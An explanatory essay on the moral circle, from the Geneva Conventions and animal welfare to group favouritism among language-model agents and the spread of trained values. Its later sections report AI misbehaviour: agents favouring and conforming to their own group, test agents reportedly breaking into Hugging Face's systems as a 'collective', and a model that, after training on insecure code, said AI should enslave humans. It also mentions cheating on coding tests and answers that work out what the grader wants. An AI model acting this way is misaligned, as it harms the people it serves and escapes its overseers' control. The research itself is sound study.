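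The laws of war also came to protect more people. In 1864 twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to care for wounded soldiers whichever side they had fought on. Later conventions protected prisoners and, in 1949, civilians. Armies have a selfish reason to obey these rules, because they want the enemy to treat their own soldiers well. They have often obeyed them selectively. In the Second World War, fewer than one in twenty British and American prisoners died in German captivity, compared with roughly 3 million of about 5.7 million Soviet prisoners, whom the Nazis regarded as racially inferior.

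Legal equality within countries has also spread widely. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and nearly every country that holds elections now lets women vote. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Rights can also disappear quickly. The Taliban excluded girls from secondary school within weeks of taking power in Afghanistan in 2021.

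### Foreign aid

Until the middle of the twentieth century, few governments regularly spent money to help foreigners in peacetime. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2024 the main donor countries gave $212 billion, or 0.33% of their national income. After adjusting for inflation, the amount was 7% lower than in 2023. The United States, then the largest donor, closed its aid agency in 2025.

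This is much less than people's answers in the 60-country survey would suggest. When respondents divided the money between a compatriot and a stranger from anywhere in the world, they gave the foreigner about 37.5% on average. To turn such a split into weights, Cappelen and his co-authors assume that each extra dollar matters less the more someone already has. Specifically, the value of an amount x is its logarithm, ln x. With the earlier weights α for the compatriot and γ for the foreigner, the respondent chooses the amounts that maximise

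α ln(x_i) + γ ln(x_o)

The best split gives each recipient money in proportion to their weight. A respondent who gives the foreigner $375 and the compatriot $625 therefore has γ/α = 375 ÷ 625 = 0.6.

Under the same assumption, an extra dollar of public spending is worth 50 times as much to someone with one-fiftieth of a compatriot's income. A voter who refuses to move another dollar from the compatriot to this foreigner is acting as though γ/α were below 1/50, or 0.02. His γ/α could still be 0.6 if he believed that less than a thirtieth of the money would do any good, because 0.6 × 50 × 1/30 = 1. Some voters are that sceptical about aid, and others think that taxes should serve the people who pay them. Even so, these reasons have to explain a very large gap between the survey answers and the budgets.

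The survey answers may be misleading. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene criticise an earlier American version that asked people to imagine recipients with equal incomes. Money buys less in the United States than in many other countries, so respondents might give the American more just to make the benefits equal, which would make them look more parochial than they are. Respondents might also ignore the poorest countries, since few people there earn as much as an average American.

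### Farm animals

In 1822 the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep, one of the first of its kind. Most rich countries now have much broader laws. The European Union has banned barren battery cages for hens since 2012, and in 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures, although this was likely to raise prices.

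Over the same period, people have come to kill far more animals. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, farmers slaughtered about 7 billion chickens in 1961 and about 76 billion in 2023, an increase from about two per person to about nine. Farmers now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of which live on industrial farms. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

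Laws often leave out the animals people eat most. The US government, for example, does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to poultry, though chickens make up the great majority of land animals killed for food there. Stated opinion is an even poorer guide to behaviour. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but in 2023 only about 5% told Gallup they were vegetarian or vegan.

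The growth of industrial farming doesn't prove that people care less about animals than they used to. Suppose the lower price is worth 5 to a shopper and the farming does 100 in harm to a chicken. A shopper who gives the chicken's welfare a weight of γ = 0.02 relative to his own buys the cheap chicken, because 5 − 0.02 × 100 = +3. His great-grandfather may have had the same γ but no industrial farm to buy from. Cheaper methods, higher incomes and a larger population can multiply the harm while concern stays the same or even rises. This is one reason the treatment of animals comes up so often in arguments about powerful AI.

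### Mass killing

A widened moral circle can narrow again, even in a wealthy, educated country or among people who know each other. Germany's Jews gained full legal equality in 1871, but the Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935, and by 1945 Germany and its collaborators had murdered about six million Jews across Europe. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers had lived beside their victims for years, and at least half a million people died in about a hundred days.

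The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run relative to population. Kirkland et al. (2022) cite him for the view that people now care more about those around them than at any time in the past. The evidence for a decline in murder and judicial torture in Europe is good. The evidence for a decline in war is weaker, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and long gaps between them can occur by chance. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to show statistically that the risk of large wars had changed.

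Killing can also decline without people becoming more concerned for one another. A strong police force can prevent murder between people who hate each other, and nuclear weapons may have prevented wars between countries whose leaders cared nothing for each other's citizens.

### Gods, ancestors and prisoners

Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that histories of the widening moral circle count only the beings that have gained moral concern. Ancient Greeks and Romans consulted gods on affairs of state, fed them and gave them treasure. Families made offerings to their ancestors and kept land partly because their ancestors were buried there. People now sell family estates, and courts often refuse to enforce conditions that the dead attached to their property. In the nineteenth century, Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

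The obvious reply is that gods don't exist. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people who stopped executing witches only because they stopped believing in them had not become kinder. Similarly, a man who stops making sacrifices because he has lost his faith has not become less caring, and he might start again if he came to believe in Zeus again.

But this reply also weakens the evidence for widening. If people once mistreated animals because they thought animals could barely feel, better treatment may reflect a change of belief rather than of values. To tell whether concern has widened, we would need to know how people in the past would have behaved if they had held our beliefs, which is very hard to find out.

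The dead are a harder case than the gods because they certainly existed. Philosophers debate whether someone can be harmed after death, and a person who believes the dead can't be harmed will see nothing wrong with ignoring a will from 1750. Some societies still treat ancestors as part of the community. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising the view of local Māori that the river is an ancestor.

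Prisoners are the most convincing of Gwern's examples, since nobody doubts that they exist and suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008, and another writer's figure of at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement on any given day. Flogging was not obviously worse than this treatment. Gwern also notes that judicial torture has come and gone several times in Europe and China, which looks more like a cycle than a trend.

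A society can also widen its moral circle for some groups while narrowing it for others. In 1933, the Nazis passed an unusually strict animal protection law and began to drive Jews out of public life. A single number for the circle's size would not show both changes.

### Safety and prosperity

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose that humans evolved to adjust the scope of their moral concern to their surroundings, much as some water fleas grow protective spines only if they detect predators. Buchanan and Powell think people become hostile to outsiders when they see signs of attack, infection or competition for scarce resources. When such threats recede, more inclusive moralities can develop and last. The signs can be false, so a government can make its citizens less inclusive by persuading them that a minority is dangerous.

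This would explain why a wide circle can shrink so quickly, and it fits the finding that people harm outsiders more when they expect an attack. Gwern gives a similar explanation for why the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. A traitor in 1780 could have handed the British a fort that protected New York, whereas hardly any modern traitor could endanger the country. Gwern suspects that this restraint would end in a real emergency.

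Kirkland and colleagues compared the size of people's moral circles across 36 countries. Circles were smaller where people trusted others less, thought society was breaking down and perceived more inequality, but actual income inequality made no difference. This fits the theory that perceived threats shrink moral circles, although people who care about few others might also be quicker to think that society is breaking down.

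Prosperity alone does not seem to be enough to widen moral circles. In the 60-country survey, people in richer countries were slightly less universalist (r = −0.24), and richer people were less universalist than their poorer compatriots. The correlation across countries came entirely from choices among compatriots. National wealth was unrelated to how people divided money between compatriots and foreigners (r = −0.01). Infectious disease made no detectable difference either. Either safety matters much less than Buchanan and Powell suppose, or national averages are too crude to show its effect.

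### Kinship, trade and religion

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) traces concern for strangers in the West to medieval marriage rules. From about the sixth century the Western Church forbade marriage between cousins, and at its strictest the ban extended to sixth cousins. People had to marry outside the clan, which weakened clans. Those who could no longer rely on relatives for work, credit and protection had to learn to deal with strangers.

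In their data, populations with longer exposure to the Western Church have weaker kinship ties, and people there are more trusting of strangers and less loyal to their in-group. The pattern also appears across 440 regions of Europe and among the children of immigrants who grew up in the same country. One measure of behaviour was parking tickets given to United Nations diplomats, whose immunity used to let them ignore the fines. According to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard news release, diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage got more tickets and paid fewer of them.

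Critics of such studies note that neighbouring regions resemble each other, so 440 regions provide far fewer than 440 independent tests. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly showed that many published links between distant history and modern outcomes were no stronger than random patterns on a map could produce. Parking fines are also an odd measure of concern, since a diplomat might pay them out of respect for rules.

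Cappelen and colleagues found support for only part of the theory. Countries with tighter kinship networks are much less universalist, as Schulz and colleagues would predict, and so are countries with a history of intensive irrigation, which requires neighbours to work closely together. But rich Western countries are not unusually universalist. Ethiopians shared the most with the more distant person, about 46%, while people in China, India and Israel shared about 26%. If weak kinship does widen concern, the medieval Church was not its only cause.

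None of these researchers treat strong families as a moral failing. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, notes that a close family provides financial insurance. A man who gives his savings to a cousin rather than a stranger may be repaying that cousin for past support.

Trade and religion could widen concern as well. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that, in economic games across 15 small-scale societies, people made fairer offers to anonymous partners if their community bought more of its food in markets or if they belonged to a world religion. But traders gain from treating strangers well, so the habit may begin as self-interest. Religion can also widen concern while limiting it to fellow believers. In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues found that people in eight societies were more generous to distant strangers of their own religion if they believed in a god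 who watches and punishes.

The causal evidence for democracy is somewhat better. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, holding country and age constant. They also compared immigrants living in the same country who came from more and less democratic places. In both comparisons, people with more experience of democracy were more universalist. However, the effect of living longer under democracy was statistically significant only after the researchers corrected for respondents who seemed to have reversed their answers, giving most of the money to the stranger by mistake.

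A large study of behaviour casts doubt on most of these explanations. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues combined about 1,500 experiments from 70 societies in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*. In these experiments, strangers could pay to benefit one another. People cooperated to a similar degree everywhere, and institutions, religion and trust explained none of the small differences between societies. However, the experiments often involve students, who may differ less across societies than other people do. They also mostly pair people with strangers from their own society, so people could cooperate in them and still neglect foreigners.

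### Cooperation with strangers over time

Researchers have run the same cooperation games for decades, so they can measure change directly. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues combined 511 American experiments from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* (Walters, 2022) reports that the cooperation rate rose from 38% to 46%, or a little over one percentage point per decade. It rose along with urbanisation, wealth, inequality and the share of people living alone.

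Paul van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests in VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* that people who constantly depend on strangers gradually learn to cooperate with them. In *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2023) combined 254 experiments from 1999 to 2019 and found that cooperation also rose in China, by a larger amount and over a shorter time.

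Surveys in both countries show that trust in other people fell over roughly the same period. If players had cooperated only because they expected others to, cooperation would probably have fallen too. The rise in cooperation may therefore reflect a stronger norm of cooperation or more concern for strangers. It may also reflect changes in who volunteers for experiments or how researchers design them, though the American study tried to adjust for such differences.

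Most participants were young adults, often students playing with other students, so the results are better evidence of how people treat strangers at home than of how they treat foreigners or rival groups. Age differences in the 60-country survey might help fill this gap. A 20-year-old gave the more distant person 4.7 percentage points more than an 80-year-old did. Concern will slowly widen if this is a difference between generations, but not if people become more parochial as they age. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

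### How wide concern is now

The usual measure of a person's moral circle is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016. People place 30 entities, such as a relative, a foreigner, a chicken, a tree and a murderer, in one of four zones. Each entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 in the fringes and 0 outside them, so totals range from 0 to 90. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that the scale allows for degrees of concern because earlier measures asked only whether something was inside or outside the moral circle.

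The total can hide important differences. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the rest scores 45. Someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes also scores 45, despite excluding nothing and putting nothing in the inner circle.

People place the entities in a very consistent order. *The developmental origins of moral concern* describes adults as putting family, friends and in-group members at the centre, out-groups further away, and animals and the environment near the edge, while leaving villains out altogether. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* found much the same order in four Chinese studies, where murderers were also left out.

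Individuals vary far more than countries do. In the 60-country survey, about 26% of people divided the money equally every time, while 17% gave the stranger no more than a fifth. Country explained only 8.4% of the variation, although some of the rest is probably error. People who shared more with strangers were somewhat more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month.

The most famous picture of moral circles comes from a study of American politics, and it is famous largely because people misread it. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) showed 131 Americans a diagram of 16 rings. The innermost was immediate family, the ninth was all people on all continents, and the outermost was all things in existence, including rocks. Participants clicked on the ring that best showed how far their moral circle extended. In heat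 maps of these clicks, conservatives cluster nearer the centre and liberals further out.

A click on an outer ring of the maps includes everything inside it, so somebody who clicks on "all mammals" is including her children as well as whales. Social media users and the US Department of Homeland Security nevertheless presented the maps as proof that liberals care more about animals and strangers than about their own families. Big Think identifies this as the main misreading. The original caption made it easier by describing the maps as showing the "highest moral allocation".

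levon003 (2024), who reanalyzed the data, explains that the same participants allocated concern in a separate task, dividing a fixed number of "moral units" among the 16 categories. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (r = 0.32). Because the number of units was fixed, giving more to whales left less for children, so Waytz and colleagues ran another study with unlimited units. The correlation was weaker (r = 0.14), and conservatives and liberals gave similar totals to humans and to non-humans.

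Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues tested the claim about families directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They used a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples totaling 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899. Liberals and conservatives both rated those closest to them highest. Liberals expressed more concern for distant people and for nature, but no less for their families. When given 100 points to divide, liberals gave slightly less to family and friends than conservatives did, though family and friends still came first.

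Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that political differences in concern for distant beings were modest, often accounting for 1% to 3% of the variation. Law would next like to use choices that require real sacrifice, because people give up nothing when they rate a coral reef highly or give it ten imaginary points.

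## Group favouritism in language-model agents

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in text written mostly by people who favour their own groups, so a model could pick up group favouritism without ever belonging to a group. Developers now also use models as agents that make decisions and interact with one another, so researchers can run experiments like Tajfel's on them.

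### "We are" and "they are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete 2,000 sentences each, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could continue from those two words alone, all but four were more positive about "we" and all but six were more negative about "they".

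Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". If half the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, about 66% of the "We are" sentences would be. In human writing from the web, which developers use to train models, the odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively.

Models also trained on people's judgements of their answers generally showed less of both biases. But further training can make the biases much worse. When Hu and colleagues trained several older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, the difference for positive sentences rose from 86% to 361%, and for negative sentences from 83% to 550%. They then trained a small model, GPT-2, on the tweets with every positive sentence about "us" and every negative sentence about "them" removed. Its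 biases ended up about as low as before this training, or lower.

The biases clearly depend on a model's training text, but they don't show that the model has an ingroup of its own. When one version of GPT-2 continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", "we" referred to an imaginary writer's group.

### AI systems and humans as separate groups

A model might still favour other AI systems over people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed five models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models had to choose which item to buy or recommend, and the prompts did not reveal who had written what. Thirteen research assistants made the same choices for text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The item with the model's description won this often:

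| Item | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People usually chose the human-written advertisements over GPT-4's, which suggests that the models did not prefer GPT-4's simply because they were better. The comparison is rough because only six people judged each kind of item. Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, though the researchers showed every pair in both orders to reduce this effect.

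Laurito and colleagues think a model may judge things more favourably when they are described in its own style. The effect may also come partly from signs of a human writer's race, class or nationality, which model-written prose lacks. Neither explanation requires a model to recognise other models or care about them, but under both, a seller who writes her own advertisements loses customers.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them allocate points between pairs of recipients, where a gain for one meant a loss for the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AI agents, but divided the points roughly evenly when told that the other group was entirely human. The favouritism returned when they were unsure whether the others were really human.

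These agents seem to have learned to treat humans fairly, but only when they are confident the other party is human. This gives people little protection online, where an agent often can't tell whether a customer is a person or another program.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied whom models believe. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong one. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. With labels, they switched this often:

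| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Own model family and another | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Models followed other AI assistants more often than humans, but they did not discount humans the way they discounted other outsiders. The difference between 11.8% and 13.3% is not reliable. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because models are trained to defer to people, or because they assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

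A correct answer from a single outsider raised models' agreement with the in-group's wrong answer to 21.4%. But when the researchers asked models to reason step by step before answering, average agreement fell to 8.1% with a wrong in-group and 5.6% with a wrong out-group. Neither figure was reliably different from the new baseline of 6.7%. Much of the effect may therefore come from models answering without reasoning first.

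AI systems do not consistently side with one another. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* tested eight models that had to delegate decisions to a human expert or an algorithm, and found that their biases towards the two were inconsistent.

### Agents that can see group labels

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) followed societies of 20 agents for 500 turns, using six fairly small models. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. At each turn an agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or ignore it, among other actions. Each agent kept a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, and the score rose after kind acts and fell after unkind ones.

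When the agents couldn't see their partners' labels, they trusted both groups equally. When they could, every model favoured its own group, and by the end the gap in trust ranged from 0.014 to 0.100. No model criticised or gossiped more. One Llama model mostly paid compliments in either case, but it complimented insiders about 12 percentage points more often and gave outsiders more neutral responses. As in most human experiments, the bias came from extra kindness to insiders. Counting compliments and insults without checking who received them would not have revealed it.

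Lee also limited how often agents could make their most generous moves, expecting that scarcity might widen the gap in trust. The gap did not grow in any model.

Agents can show favouritism even without group names. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents invented personalities and found that they accepted wrong answers more often from agents with similar personalities. Hiding the personalities brought this bias close to zero. Labels that name each agent's model family can reduce cooperation, according to *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

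### When generosity has a cost

Lee's agents saw both the labels and a growing record of how much they trusted one another, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) separated the two in experiments with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic.

The basic experiment placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, while a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. Chen varied whether the agent could see the group names, whether it could see the log and whether it already knew the recipients. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's, so it can range from −10 to +10.

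In earlier experiments of this kind, agents could not keep any points. Chen compared that version with one in which they could. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear label effect, adding a visible label without a log raised favouritism by a median of about 6 points when agents could not keep points, but only about 2 when they could.

The formula for u shows how choices can exaggerate a preference when the chooser gives up nothing herself. If α = 0.21 and γ = 0.20, she values the two groups almost equally. But giving all ten points to the insider is worth 2.1 to her, while an even split is worth 2.05, so she gives the outsider nothing. In the human experiments, selfish people also looked most parochial when they were dividing other people's money.

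However, the label's effect fell partly because agents had fewer points left to divide unequally. Without a log, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. The label still affected how they divided the rest, though much less in absolute terms. A 2-point gap in a gift of 5 points is still a 70–30 split. A language model also has no use for points after the game, so giving them away is a sacrifice only to the extent that the instructions define it as one.

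Once giving had a cost, the log mattered more than the label on most models. The table shows six of the eighteen:

| Model | Added by label, free giving | Added by label, costly giving | Added by history, costly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
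| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When given both the label and the log, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all ten points to the insider. The log added about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and for most of them the effect grew as the agents played more rounds. Agents with a log also kept far fewer points for themselves, so they had apparently learned to be more generous as well as to favour insiders.

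The effect extended to strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers whom the agent knew only by their labels and a log entry recording their arrival. For GPT-4.1 mini, history added 3.49 points of favouritism between these newcomers, almost as much as between agents it knew. Like the men in the Zurich experiment, Chen's agents knew little about the others except their group and what they had given, which may be why the effect extended so easily to strangers.

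When Chen hid the labels, agents still favoured insiders they had played with. But the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models once those insiders appeared under new names. The agents had been recognising individuals, so without a label they could not extend the bias to anyone else.

### When the agent's own group favours the other side

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one version each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth kept the partisan groups but made one insider stingy towards the agent and one outsider generous, and the agent had to choose between those two. Giving still had a cost, and the labels were hidden. Favouritism towards the insider was as follows:

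| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

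All eighteen models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that they conform to whatever they see their group do. The eleven stronger OpenAI models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider, while the four smallest preferred the insider.

GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real play, but it strongly favoured its own group after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. Its apparent impartiality in real play came from following a fair history that its own even splits had created. Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in real play, but it barely favoured its own group even when everyone else favoured theirs. It did copy its group's generosity towards the other group, so it seems to conform to generosity but not to favouritism.

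Retaliation could explain some of the reversal, because insiders who give most of their points to the other group leave little for their own group, including the agent. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have an agent watch its group favour outsiders but still treat the agent itself well.

Chen also tested what happens when two members of an agent's own group turn against it and the rest go along. When agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to join another group, at least 92% did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. On the same number of models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's stated attachment better than an apology or the return of the stolen points. This fits the idea that agents are guided by the group as a whole. But another prediction failed. When a prize-winner shared the winnings with the group, agents did not change how they treated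 its other members. Chen suggests that agents learn a norm only from repeated behaviour, which is plausible, but Chen proposed this after seeing the result.

The size of these effects also depends on how the instructions are worded. When Chen rewrote them in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10. Chen therefore limits the strong claim about history to nine of the more capable models, in which the effect persisted through every rewording.

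### Group preference, imitation or conformity

A fixed preference for one's own group is the least convincing explanation for these results. It could explain the 2 points that a label still adds when giving has a cost, but an agent with such a preference should not switch sides so readily when its group does.

Imitation of human text better explains the effect of labels alone. The models' training data includes writing about group loyalty, and probably about Tajfel's experiments too. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) shows how much this can matter, using a conformity experiment in which people agree with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. An open model from OpenAI never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either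 case.

Something similar may have happened in Chen's experiments when giving was free. Between 54% and 58% of those choices gave one recipient everything, but only 25% did after Chen deleted a sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way. That sentence may have made the task look like a test of group loyalty. In Bose's own version of the point-sharing task, the main finding was the model's refusals to take part, so the choices it did make are hard to interpret.

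Conformity explains the effects of history better. Chen rightly argues that a model reciting what it had read about group bias would not favour the other group, but a model that predicts text might also just continue whatever pattern it finds in a log. People conform partly because they want to belong, and a model could make the same choices without wanting to belong.

Results from GPT-6 Astra provide some evidence against the idea that models simply continue their own past behaviour. It split points almost evenly when Chen showed it only a log of its own past favouritism (a difference of 0.23), but favoured the insider by 4.96 points when it saw only what others had done. It was evidently responding to the others, but it is unclear whether it was following their example or returning their favours.

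Agents can develop group bias without learning from human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned only from images and reward, and came to favour agents of one colour over those of another. They had more experience with that colour and had learned to associate it with reward, much like the child in the earlier calculation. Enough good experiences with the other colour removed the bias, but removing it took longer than acquiring it.

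Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell why agents act as a group. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues recount in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that the agents had separate tasks but shared discoveries, adopted one another's goals and sometimes called themselves a "collective". The agents may have identified with one another, or they may just have found cooperation useful and used a human word for it.

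Conformity also makes a model's behaviour depend on the agents it interacts with. A society of GPT-6 Astra agents stays fair because each one opens with an even split and then sees only even splits. The same model would probably start favouring its own group if it joined agents that already favoured theirs, and a developer who tested it only with copies of itself would miss this.

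## How broadly trained values spread in language models, and whom they cover

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will face, so much of its behaviour depends on what it learned from the examples it saw. It can learn the wrong lesson and still get a perfect score in training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it and kept going right. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

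A language model could make the same kind of mistake about whom to be kind to. If it helped only human users in training, it might learn to help only users, all people, or anything that can suffer.

### From insecure code to general malice

Values can also spread much further than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were malicious, as were about 6% of its answers to a wider set. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

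The apparent motive behind the code mattered. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become malicious. The model trained without that explanation had apparently learned more about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage someone's program than about code.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced a stronger effect with bad medical advice, and then investigated why the model's bad behaviour spread beyond medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects did not prevent the spread, but penalising any change in the model's answers on those subjects did. A narrow solution therefore exists, but the general one fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change to the network and withstood random disturbance better. When the researchers removed the penalty, the narrow model drifted towards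 malicious behaviour in general.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a network already has a strong internal signal for answering like a malicious person and a faint one for giving bad medical advice only. Each unit of weight on the first signal shifts the answer by 4, and each unit on the second shifts it by 1. The training examples require a shift of 4, so either a weight of 1 on the first signal or a weight of 4 on the second would be enough. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so it stops at weights of about 0.94 and 0.24, respectively. The malicious signal supplies 3.76 of the required 4, and it also affects answers on every other subject.

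A model trained on human writing could easily have such a strong signal, because stories contain many villains and few characters who behave badly only in matters of medicine.

The spread is uneven, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training to partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that fitted the training examples as well while doing less damage elsewhere.

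### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, ran the opposite experiment at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded 15 good traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness. A second model received the same amount of training without these conversations. On 53 tests that had not been part of the training, the first model scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average and did better on 44. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

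Another model was trained in good behaviour using only conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Rewarding general helpfulness in the multi-subject conversations produced no significant improvement, so the gains came from the rewards for good behaviour rather than from the conversations themselves.

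The trained model also refused more requests on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), but it still did better on the questions both models answered. A more important caveat is that many of the tests measure some form of honesty. A model that learns honesty in medicine and then shows it in programming has applied one trait to a new subject, which is less surprising than acquiring a new trait.

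Good behaviour can evidently spread, but it isn't clear whether it spreads as readily as bad behaviour, because no experiment here compares equal amounts of both. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on good traits may protect against the spread of bad behaviour. When they trained models to give bad medical advice, a general alignment score fell by 0.36 in a model without prior reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the model trained on good traits. Because the first model had no reinforcement learning, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

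### What varied training favours

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for how traits spread, which George Price published in 1970. Researchers now apply it to models:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an individual shows a trait, w is its number of offspring, and a bar means an average. The first term, selection, is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers take the place of individuals, and reward takes the place of number of offspring.

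Suppose that half of a model's answers involve working out what the grader wants, and that 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. If training copied answers in proportion to their success, the share involving this habit would rise from 50% to 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 54.5%. The habit would spread because it was correlated with success, even though nobody rewarded it directly.

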